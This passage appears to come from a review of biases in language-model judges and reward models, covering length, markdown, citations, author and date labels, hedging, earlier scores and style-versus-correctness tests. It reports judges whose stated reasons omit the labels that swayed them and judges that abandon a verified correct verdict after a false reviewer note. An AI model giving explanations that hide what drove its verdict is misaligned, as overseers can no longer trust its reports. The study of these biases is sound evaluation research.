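A program can make both kinds of edit without a language model. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, padded answers by repeating sentences and truncated them by dropping sentences from the end. The judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, chose the padded answer in 7.5% of comparisons in English, 17.5% in both Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each figure comes from 40 comparisons based on only ten answers, so English and Hindi differ by just seven verdicts (3 against 10). KC did not report the truncation results separately, so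 it is hard to tell whether this judge noticed the repetition or just preferred shorter text.

### Five judges and 50 expanded answers

Padding in real answers is usually harder to spot than repeated sentences. In *Judging the Judges* (not the position bias study of the same title), Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 short answers without adding facts. Soumik also made 25 truncation pairs by cutting long answers at a sentence boundary to about 40% of their length.

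The length score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. The scores changed a great deal between the paper's first version and Soumik's revision.

| Judge | Length score, first version | Length score, revised version | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | 100% |
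| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | 100% |

The first version of Soumik's paper concluded that all five judges preferred shorter answers. It always put the expanded answer in the first slot and counted every vote for that slot as a vote for length. But 16 of the 50 "expansions" were shorter than the originals. The revised version counts the words in each answer, and three of the five scores changed sign. Soumik concludes that Llama and the two Gemini models favor longer answers, Claude leans toward shorter ones and GPT-4o is neutral.

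The revised scores still include the 16 failed expansions, which don't test padding. If both versions scored the same verdicts, arithmetic can separate the failed expansions from the real ones. For Llama, the answer in the first slot won 10 fewer verdicts than the answer in the second (−0.20 × 50), while the longer answer won 22 more than the shorter (+0.44 × 50). Both margins are possible only if the longer answer led by 6 on the 34 real expansions and by 16 on the 16 failed ones.

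| Judge | Lead of the longer answer on 34 real expansions | Lead of the longer answer on 16 failed expansions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3 | +15 |
| GPT-4o | −7 | +5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −22 | +16 |

If this reconstruction is right, most of the apparent verbosity bias comes from failed expansions, where the longer answer was the original and may well have been better. When the expanded answer really was longer, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred it only slightly, and Claude strongly preferred the shorter answer.

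Position is still a confound, because Soumik did not repeat the length pairs in the opposite order. A judge that favoured the second position would also seem to dislike the real expansions. Claude can't have favoured the second position everywhere, since it picked the complete answer in every truncation pair, and the complete answer always came first. But because that order was fixed, the truncation results could partly reflect a preference for the first position.

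### Faults in generated test items

Counting the words or reading a sample of the pairs would have revealed the failed expansions. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a worse case from the author's own work. Three judges had to pick the factual answer in pairs where the other answer was false. A language model had written both answers in the Turkish pairs, while the English pairs came from HaluEval, a public benchmark. One judge, GLM-5.2, was right on about 64% of the Turkish pairs and 96% of the English ones.

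The gap came from a five-token limit that was meant for the judges' one-letter replies but also applied to the model writing the answers. Most of the false answers were fragments of an opening phrase such as "Of course", and 12% were copies of the factual answer, which made the question impossible. With the limit fixed, GLM's accuracy on these pairs was 100%. Ballı found the error by reading 20 of the false answers. Before that, the gap had persisted when the sample grew from 50 pairs to 500, and it had disappeared when a different model wrote the answers, which seemed to point to an interaction between writer and judge.

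More data could not reveal this fault because every added pair had it too. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each batch before calculating anything. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that n random items include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 30% of items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty item. Soumik's expansions failed 32% of the time, so reading 13 of them would almost certainly have revealed a failure. A sample of 13 is less reliable for rarer faults. At a 10% fault rate, the same chance requires reading 44 items.

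Mechanical edits are easier to check. Ballı wrote a program to change a number in 50 sentences and made it skip some of them without reporting it. Comparing each sentence with its original caught every skipped edit. However, a repeated sentence or altered number may not resemble the flaws of real answers.

### The same content in markdown or plain prose

Formatting can be easier to isolate than length because an experimenter can leave the words almost unchanged. Soumik also made 50 pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold text. In the first version, the markdown answer always came first, and all five judges had style scores between 0.76 and 0.92. The revised version also uses the opposite order and averages the two.

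The table shows the revised scores, where +1 means markdown always won. The last column comes from a small check in which Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two formats on 30 of the pairs.

| Judge | All topics | Maths and reasoning | Creative writing | Chose markdown on the 30 checked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
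| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | – | 57% |

GPT-4o's score fell from at least 0.76 to 0.10. If its verdicts in the original order stayed the same, its score with markdown second must have been about −0.56 or lower, so it usually picked the prose answer when that came first. Most of its apparent preference for markdown was a preference for the first answer.

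Soumik had also tested for position bias and found almost none, with scores of at most 0.04 for every judge. But the two answers in that test were identical, and judges often recognise this and call a tie. A test of any other cue therefore needs to present each pair of answers in both orders, even if the judge looks balanced on identical text.

For the two Gemini models and Claude, the preference for markdown is large and remains after averaging over both orders. Whether it is a bias depends on how much readers value the formatting. Soumik argues that it is a bias because the judges chose markdown much more often than the two people did. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so they had no clear shared preference. Soumik excluded the answers of a third volunteer, who picked "Response 1" all 30 times.

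Two people are too few to establish what readers want, and judges can pick markdown more often than people do without preferring it more strongly. Suppose markdown makes every answer very slightly easier to read. People, whose choices vary, might pick it 57% of the time, while a judge with the same slight preference and no randomness would pick it 100% of the time. The high rates show that the judges were more decisive than the people, though ties were allowed and would often have been the better verdict. They don't show how much better a plain answer would have to be to win.

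### Bold text, lists and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested several formatting and tone features separately. For each feature, they collected chatbot answers that contained it and removed only that feature, producing 200 pairs. They then measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the original answer, counting a tie as half a win.

| Feature | Win rate with the feature |
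|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% |
| Agreeable opening, such as "Sure" | 88.8% |
| Links | 87.3% |
| Emojis | 86.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% |
| Lists | 75.8% |

A judge indifferent to these features would score 50% in every test. The result for links is the hardest to interpret because a link can lead to useful information, so removing it may make the answer worse. Removing emojis or exclamation marks rarely has this effect.

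The researchers also looked for cases in which formatting outweighed a difference in content, because a judge that used formatting only to break ties would do little harm. One question was how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two answers reached the correct figure, about 148.5 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the second, which used more formal notation. When the researchers put parts of the first answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one instead. Adding bold text and a list to the losing answer also reversed GPT-4's preference on a question about the last word anyone will ever speak.

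These two examples were selected, so they show that such reversals happen but not how often. The gap in content may also have been small. In the shadow example, the supposedly better answer contained raw formula code such as "\frac", which would annoy a reader whose screen did not render it.

Formatting preferences also differ between models. FsfairX, a reward model tested in the same study, preferred answers with bold text 95.5% of the time but answers with emojis only 15% of the time. Another version of FsfairX, trained on data meant to reduce several biases, preferred bold text less often (77.5%) but preferred lists more often (84%, up from 68.5%).

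The preference may even depend on the length of the answer. Ballı asked judges to choose between a factual answer with a bullet point in front of it and the same answer without one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the bullet 24% of the time for English answers of one or two words and 81% of the time for Turkish answers of 16 words or more. For GLM-5.2, the rate fell from 90% to 65%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose the bullet. A bullet in front of a single word looks odd, so some change with length is reasonable. However, the two versions always appeared in the same order, so Gemini may have been choosing by position. Most of the short Turkish answers also came from different models than most of the long ones, so length may not be the only cause.

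### Has verbosity bias faded?

Norman and colleagues report that verbosity bias was very small in all 21 of their judges. The correlation they measured between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict ranged from 0.0004 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.0103 for GPT-4o-mini. They caution that they used only one prompt and one measure, but recommend that people validating judges stop giving verbosity bias a prominent place in standard pairwise tests.

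Other results point to effects that a figure near zero would not lead anyone to expect:

- Yang and colleagues added the same harmless padding to answers in LLMBar. Their verbosity score was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges, including M2.7, which had the lowest correlation in the other study. Their paper gives no formula for this score, and part of the 0.13 could be noise.
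- When Zarei and colleagues had judges compare summaries of uncontrolled length, the longer one won about 74% of the pairs with a decided winner.
- In the 2026 rerun of CALM, padding the better answer changed many verdicts, mostly because newer judges punished it.

The summary result is hard to interpret because longer summaries can contain more information. Zarei and colleagues then controlled length by counting the words in each draft and sending it back for revision until it was close to a target. They did this because models often missed the length they were asked for, and only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts were within 10% of the target. With length controlled, the longer summary won about 57% of the time, down from 74%, and winners were on average only about one word longer than losers. But the rewriting also changed how much each summary covered, so the drop combines the effect of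 extra words with the effect of extra content.

Part of the disagreement comes from averaging. If a judge picks the longer answer on 70% of writing questions and 30% of maths questions, its overall correlation with length can be zero although length matters in both. The correlation can also be near zero for a judge that rewards detail up to a point and then penalises excess. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that the direction of the length preference differs between reward models. On school maths problems, an older model built on DeBERTa chose the correct solution 83.7% of the time when that solution was verbose and 49.5% when it was concise. Four newer models all did better when the correct solution was concise.

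Even so, correlations as low as Norman and colleagues' are hard to explain. A correlation of 0.01 means, roughly, that the longer answer wins 50.5% of the time. If longer answers are better on average, an unbiased judge should show a higher correlation. Suppose the longer answer won 60% of MT-Bench's human votes, and a judge matched those votes 83% of the time, whether they favored the longer or the shorter answer. The longer answer would then win about 57% of the judge's verdicts, giving a correlation of about 0.13. Taken at face value, a correlation near zero could mean that longer answers were no better on these questions, or that they were better but the judges' bias against length cancelled out the advantage.

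The correlations are also closer to zero than sampling error would normally make them. With 2,391 pairs, a judge that ignored length would typically have a correlation of about ±0.02 from sampling error alone, but all 21 judges were within about 0.01 of zero. The judges saw the same pairs and often agreed, so these are not 21 independent results, but it is still surprising that all of them are so close to zero.

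A mismatch between lengths and verdicts could produce this pattern. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and answer X is 100 words longer than answer Y. With X first, the length difference is +100 and the verdict is "A". With Y first, the difference should become −100 and the verdict is "B". If the analysis kept +100 for both orders, the two verdicts would cancel and the correlation would be zero, even though length alone determined both verdicts. The researchers do not explain how they matched lengths to verdicts after swapping the answers, so this error is possible but not established. They plan to release every verdict, so anyone could then recalculate the correlation separately for each order.

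Even an accurate correlation between length and a judge's preference would not separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Separating them for the newest judges would require pairs in which one answer is a padded or truncated copy of the other, shown in both orders, and enough human readers to confirm that the padding adds nothing.

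## Experiments with citations, claimed majorities and confident tone

Signals of credibility can also change a judge's verdict. Some are inside the answer, such as a citation, a quotation from an expert or the words "I'm certain". Others are in the prompt around it, such as a note that 80% of people prefer the answer, an earlier score, or a label saying who wrote it. Only the signals inside the answer change the text a reader would get, so only they can make the answer better or worse.

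### When deference is reasonable

A cue around the answer can still be evidence of quality. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that answer X is better than Y, and an independent reviewer who is right 80% of the time prefers Y. The reviewer's opinion multiplies the 70-to-30 odds for X by 20/80, which leaves X with a 37% chance of being better, so the judge should change its verdict. If the judge had been 99% sure, the same opinion would only lower that to 96%, and it should keep its verdict. An informed majority or a real source that supports a claim can be evidence in the same way.

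Researchers who want to measure bias therefore have to make the cue uninformative. They can give each answer both labels in turn, draw the earlier score at random, or write a note that contradicts a known result. A changed verdict then shows that the judgment depended on the cue, which is a problem for anyone who wanted an independent opinion. But the judge usually can't know that the cue is worthless, so following it may still have been reasonable given what the prompt stated.

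### Fake references and invented majorities

In an early test, reported in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Guiming Hardy Chen and four colleagues showed people and language models answers with fake references or rich formatting, and both were swayed. According to *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), the models in this test took references as a sign of quality even when they were irrelevant or useless. Ye and colleagues followed the same method for the fake citations in CALM.

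In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) included a test of claimed majorities in a benchmark called CoBBLEr. They had 16 models compare answers to 50 questions and added a made-up statistic to the prompt, such as "85% believe that System Star is better". ChatGPT picked the named answer 86% of the time and Vicuna 81%. Random choice would give 25%, because each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to pick the named answer both times for it to count.

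GPT-4 scored 0%, which is hard to interpret. If the sentence about the majority named the same answer in both orders, a judge that ignored the sentence would still have picked that answer whenever it was better, so 0% would mean that GPT-4 avoided the majority's choice. If the sentence always named the answer in the first slot, a perfectly consistent judge would score 0%.

The researchers then changed the statistic to 0%. ChatGPT's rate fell from 86% to 0%, while Vicuna's fell only from 81% to 79%. ChatGPT's behaviour could be reasonable for a judge that treats the statistic as evidence, but Vicuna's could not, because it still favoured an answer that supposedly nobody preferred. In the CALM rerun, claimed majorities had little effect on language models from 2026.

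### Labels for the author and the date

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) labelled both answers in a pair, then swapped the labels without moving the answers. They used 100 pairs of explanations from a Reddit forum (ELI5) and 100 pairs of short stories (LitBench). Some labels described the author as a human, a human expert, a language model or unknown. Others dated the text to 1950 or 2025. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both run at temperature 0, picked the better answer in each pair and gave a short reason.

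GPT-4o picked the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other was labelled 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped, a shift of 30 percentage points towards the newer label. The table shows the shift towards the first label in each row.

| Labels | GPT-4o, explanations | Gemini, explanations | GPT-4o, stories | Gemini, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | 30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
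| Expert or unknown | 18 | – | – | – |
| Human or unknown | 7 | 3 | 14 | 6 |
| Human or language model | 4 | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Language model or unknown | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

These are net shifts, so changes in opposite directions cancel out and the number of changed verdicts may be higher. With 100 pairs per test, a shift of 3 to 7 points is weak evidence on its own. But the shifts in all 12 comparisons in the last three rows are in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

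None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. They justified the verdicts with qualities such as clarity and completeness. This omission is arguably a bigger problem than the shift itself, because a user could discount the date if a judge gave it as a reason. A recent date is some reason to trust a scientific explanation, but a much worse reason to prefer a story.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found that some of them do mention labels. When choosing between explanations, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. When judging stories, they mentioned the date in only 0% and 5% of their reasons, yet their verdicts shifted nearly as much, by 31 and 29 points. The biggest shift in the study, 74 points, occurred when Qwen3 judged stories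 by supposedly educated and uneducated authors. It mentioned education in only 13% of its reasons.

A judge may also mention a label that barely affects its verdicts. Qwen3 referred to the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on ELI5, although swapping the labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Reading a judge's explanations is therefore a poor way to find out which labels affect it, while swapping the labels tests this directly.

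### Doubt and confidence inside the answer

A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" is harder to classify than a label, because unsure writers are wrong more often. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) dealt with this by giving the judge a reference answer and asking only whether another answer matched it, so a hedge had no bearing on the correct verdict. GPT-4o inserted common expressions of doubt or confidence into the answers, and people checked and corrected the edits.

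In a second test, the judge had to pick the correct answer from a pair without a reference, with results averaged over both orders. The table shows how often each judge accepted a correct GPT-4 answer in the first test and how often it picked the correct answer in the second.

| Judge | Accepted: plain | Accepted: confident | Accepted: hedged | Picked: both plain | Picked: only the correct answer hedged |
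|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

Hedging lowered the acceptance rate of GPT-4's correct answers by 19 points when GPT-4o was the judge and by 47 points when Llama 3 8B was. It did not lower the rate for GPT-4's answers when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The effect also depended on which system wrote the answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, the drop was only 6.6 points for correct answers from Microsoft's New Bing chatbot.

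Hedges also made most of the judges more likely to reject wrong answers. Llama 3 8B correctly rejected 47% of GPT-4's plain wrong answers and 87% of the hedged ones, but it also became stricter with right answers. Some of the hedges were strong, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a judge might treat an answer that starts this way as a refusal. Nine people who marked a sample of the answers were not stricter with the hedged ones.

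The five judges preferred plain answers to both confident and hedged ones. They picked the correct answer 2 to 10 points less often when it alone sounded confident than when both answers were plain. For all five, a hedged correct answer did slightly better against a confident wrong answer than against a plain wrong one.

Hedging can greatly lower a model's ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, answers from a stronger GPT model beat those from a weaker one 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a drop of 1.57 in relative strength, or about 270 Elo points. Some of the drop may be reasonable, because both answers were sometimes correct and a reader might prefer the one without needless doubt. But training a model on such verdicts would teach it to hide its uncertainty.

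### Earlier scores and reviewers' notes

Many systems have a judge score a text, send it back for revision and score it again. If the first score stays in the prompt, it can affect the second. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance. In one version of the prompt, they described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. They chose that score at random from below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

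Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average when the prompt included an earlier score and an attempt number. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell by only 0.03. Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Each result averages many repeated calls, so random variation between runs explains little of it. Because the prompt gained both pieces of information, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the earlier score.

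Anchoring normally means that an estimate moves towards a number shown beforehand. GPT-4.1 showed this pattern on a summary, where its score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. On one creative writing task, the value of the earlier score made hardly any difference. The chance that GPT-4.1 gave a score beginning with 5 was 93% without an earlier score and almost zero with one, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

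Earlier labels had a similar effect in a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of the items. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it did not see the old label and 11.3% when it did. The researchers also gave it false labels for items the older classifier had got right. Of the 167 that GPT-4.1 classified correctly without a label, it switched to the false label on 17. A previous label can be useful evidence, but the older classifier was right on only about half the items in this study.

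A judge that can check the facts itself has less reason to defer. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. The judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task, such as moving 200 rows of data into a new database. The researchers then added a note claiming that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict from the judge's.

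The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In the database example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had moved and still failed the agent. By another model's classification, 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful changes followed this pattern, in which the judge checks the work, reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the note. The judge in the worked example, which was 99% sure, likewise should have kept its verdict.

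Brown and colleagues compared the majority verdict from three runs with the note to the majority verdict from three runs without it. Taking majorities reduces noise but does not remove it, so noise could account for part of the weaker effects. For example, a note whose author admitted to having "only skimmed" the work changed about one correct verdict in ten.

The researchers also varied the wording of the note for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The note claimed that a failed task contained a particular type of error, and the researchers counted how many extra error types the judge reported. The effect was largest when the note used "definitely", followed by "likely", "appears" and "might". It was also larger when the claim came from a domain expert than from another language model. A note that named a reviewer but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

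Confident wording thus strengthened a reviewer's claim about the work, whereas in the 2024 experiment it slightly weakened an answer. The two results are compatible because a judge can adopt a confident reviewer's opinion but still has to evaluate a confident answer. The judges and tasks also differed, so a direct comparison would require testing the newer judges on confident and hedged answers too.

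### Why some studies find trust in citations and others distrust

The 2024 experiment by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues found that references made answers more attractive to judges. *Style Outweighs Substance* found the opposite with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Adding real references on the general subject of each question lowered the scores, as did a second attempt that added five to seven references related to GPT-4's own answers. In the CALM rerun, every judge except the oldest also penalised fake citations.

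GPT-4o favoured explanations labelled as an expert's in *The Silent Judge* but penalised citations in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* Newer judges may be more sceptical, but that can't fully explain why the same model responded differently. The type of cue probably matters too. The judge can't check a label in the prompt that presents the author as an expert, but it has to assess a citation as part of the answer, and the citation can look invented or irrelevant.

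The quality of the citations also differs between studies. Some of CALM's fake quotations were absurd enough to justify distrust. The references in *Style Outweighs Substance* were real, but they were sometimes irrelevant to the answer's claims and added clutter. A judge could penalise both kinds and still credit a source that supports the answer.

AuthorityBench compares real and fabricated citations directly, but it tests how models respond to single claims, not how they compare answers. In this benchmark, presented in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. Another model marked each response as accurate or hallucinated. Fabricated citations raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. Real citations also raised it for six of the seven models,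 though those used for general-knowledge claims came from other fields and did not match the claims.

The researchers describe this as deference to authority, but denying a true claim that comes with a citation looks more like distrust. A model that deferred to the citation should have been more willing to accept the claim. On false claims, fabricated citations lowered error rates for the Llama, Claude and GPT models, which also fits distrust. They raised error rates for the two Gemma models and Phi-4, which fits deference. The prestige of the cited journal made no consistent difference.

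If judges differ as much as these models do, the choice of judge could partly explain why the studies disagree. *Style Outweighs Substance* tested references with only one judge, so its result may not apply to judges from other model families.

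## Tests where the better-written answer is wrong

Most of the experiments described so far add a cue and check whether the verdict changes. A harsher test pairs a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one, so that style and truth point in opposite directions:

> Question: What is 15% of 80?
>
> Answer A: 12
>
> Answer B: We can split this into two easy steps. First, **10%** of 80 is 8. Next, **5%** is half of that, which is 5. Adding the two gives **13**.

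The verdict should be "A". If a judge picks the polished answer on 40 of 100 such pairs, it is tempting to conclude that style beat truth 40 times. But a judge that can't do the arithmetic would also make mistakes, whatever it thinks of bold text. Three imaginary judges show the problem:

| Judge | Polished answer is wrong | Both answers in the same style | Polished answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
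| Always knows the right answer, but lets style overrule it 40% of the time | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Knows the right answer 60% of the time, otherwise picks the polished one | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Knows the right answer 20% of the time, otherwise guesses | 60% | 60% | 60% |

All three are right on 60% of the conflicting pairs, though the third has no style preference. Telling them apart requires the other two kinds of pair.

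According to *AdaJudge* (2026), the reward model benchmark *RM-Bench* contains about 1,330 prompts, each with a good and a bad answer in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown. Matching every good version with every bad one makes nine pairs per prompt. The two answers share a style in three pairs, the good answer has the fancier style in another three, and the bad answer has it in the remaining three. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a model that rewards content should do well on all nine pairs, while one that relies on length or markdown should do badly on the three where the bad answer is fancier.

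*RM-Bench* (2024) reports that, in the original tests, one of the best reward models was right on 70.1% of all pairs but only 46.6% of pairs where the worse answer had the fancier style. If the overall figure weights the nine style pairings equally, the model was right about 82% of the time on the other six. It could usually identify the better answer when the worse one wasn't fancier, so lack of knowledge explains only part of its errors.

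*SteerRM* (2026) suppressed internal features linked to formatting in six reward models. Accuracy rose by 3.4 to 10.3 percentage points when the wrong answer had the better formatting, and fell by an average of 5.1 points when the correct answer did. Formatting had therefore caused some of the models' errors and some of their correct verdicts.

### Detailed wrong answers and short correct ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the number of factual errors and the quality of the English. They edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. GPT-4 and Claude-1 then compared every pair in both orders, and 20 people with at least a master's degree judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The table shows the resulting Elo ratings for six of the 12 kinds of answer. The last column gives the ratings when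 GPT-4 judged accuracy alone.

| Answer | Experts | Claude-1 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1162 | 1320 | 1482 | 1200 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 1029 | 1052 | 1096 | 1158 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1108 | 904 | 771 | 1018 |
| One minor factual error | 1137 | 1265 | 1415 | 1120 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1024 | 1182 | 1206 | 993 |
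| Several major factual errors | 892 | 979 | 861 | 794 |

Overall, GPT-4 rated answers with several minor errors 110 points above short correct ones, which implies that it would prefer the flawed answer about 65% of the time. It even rated answers with major errors above correct answers with bad grammar. One of the major errors was advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

The last column shows that GPT-4 had noticed many of these errors. When it judged accuracy alone, it ranked both kinds of correct answer above the answers with several errors. In its explanations, it also sometimes pointed out major errors in an answer but still preferred that answer to a short correct one.

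It is less clear whether they were biased. The general prompt listed "level of detail" as a criterion, so GPT-4 had some reason to reward the longer answers. Many of the minor errors were also harmless, such as an invented meditation teacher called John Zen. The effect of grammar is harder to defend, because bad grammar lowered a correct answer's score by 182 points even when only accuracy was judged, although some of the sentences may have been hard to understand.

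*Style Outweighs Substance* compared more directly how much different faults affect a judge's scores. The researchers took one model's answers to the questions in Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares each answer with a fixed opponent's, and introduced the same kind of fault into all of them. They then measured how far the model's score fell with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
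|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A reader would probably rank these penalties differently. But the researchers did not check whether the judge had detected the false facts, and a judge that missed most of them would also impose a small penalty, however heavily it weighted accuracy. Sarcasm is hard to miss, and heavy compression may remove useful detail.

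In another test, the researchers had four judges rate several models on five criteria as well as overall. The overall scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.73 with safety. These correlations don't show that style determined the verdicts, because each judge gave both scores and its overall impression may have influenced its style rating.

The paper also compared the judge's rankings with benchmarks that have fixed correct answers. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto had a correlation of only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench. With so few models, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The mismatch is clearer in a single model whose Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 18.0 to 40.8 after further training on preferences. On the paper's own collection of 19 benchmarks, the model's safety score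 rose by 5.0 points and its instruction-following score by 1.9, but its world knowledge score fell by 1.8.

### Good answers to the wrong instruction

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, which tests whether a judge prefers the answer that follows the instruction. Gaps in a judge's factual knowledge are less of a problem in this test, because the judge can always compare an answer with the instruction in its prompt. In 319 of the 419 pairs, one answer looks good but doesn't do what the user wanted.

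To make many of these pairs, the researchers looked for two similar instructions. A weak model answered the first, and a stronger writer answered the second. The judge was given both answers but only the first instruction. If that instruction were "name three French rivers" and the second "describe a boat trip in France", the correct answer would be a bare list and the wrong one a charming travel story. The researchers discarded pairs that ChatGPT mostly judged correctly, then checked the rest by hand. On a sample of 60, two of the paper's authors who had not built the pairs agreed on 57.

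GPT-4 was right on 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the misleading ones. Adding a few general rules to the prompt, such as prioritising whether an answer follows the instruction, raised accuracy on the misleading pairs to 80.8%. The rules contained no information about the answers, so GPT-4 must have been able to detect the fault in many of the cases it had got wrong. When it also wrote out its reasoning, accuracy fell to 76.6%, and Zeng and colleagues observed that the reasoning often favoured the more attractive answer.

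Two reward models were right on only 31% and 38% of the misleading pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so something in the wrong answers must have raised their scores. ChatGPT also scored below chance, but that is weaker evidence because the researchers selected pairs that ChatGPT tended to get wrong.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Small judges still make many errors on LLMBar. *VERA* (2026) introduces a training method that gave a judge with 8 billion parameters 65.0% accuracy on the misleading pairs, compared with 59.6% for the best rival method. For a judge with 14 billion parameters, the figures were 70.2% and 57.1%. Both VERA scores are below GPT-4's 73.1% from 2023.

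The same two judges scored 57.2% and 62.1% on JudgeBench, where a single model wrote both answers in each pair. The correct and incorrect answers should therefore be fairly similar in style, so these low scores are better explained by an inability to identify correct answers than by style bias. A judge that often can't identify the correct answer would also make many errors in a style-conflict test, even if polish had no effect on its judgments.

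Judges can also accept a wrong answer when they see it alone. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, at 53.5%, but it also rejected about one in six valid items. The judges assessed one piece of feedback at a time, so a preference for the better-written of two answers can't explain the result. They may have failed to spot the errors or been reluctant to reject anything.

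The best evidence on stronger judges comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. One of its tests compared a clearly written answer with a sound but clumsier one, then added nonsensical reasoning to the clearer answer. As described earlier, GPT-4o and the language models of 2026 usually changed their verdict when the flaw was added. But the flaws were deliberately nonsensical, which makes them easier to spot than one wrong number in a long calculation.

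Style still matters where quality is harder to check. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that judges of scientific ideas respond to how an idea is written up, even when its content stays the same. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from real votes in which people preferred an answer to one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown. That test measures agreement with the voters, who could have been wrong about the facts.

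### Wrong answers from stronger models

Answers from better models may be more convincing even when they are wrong. In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had open models solve maths problems from three collections. Judges then saw each pair of solutions in both orders and decided whether both, one or neither was correct.

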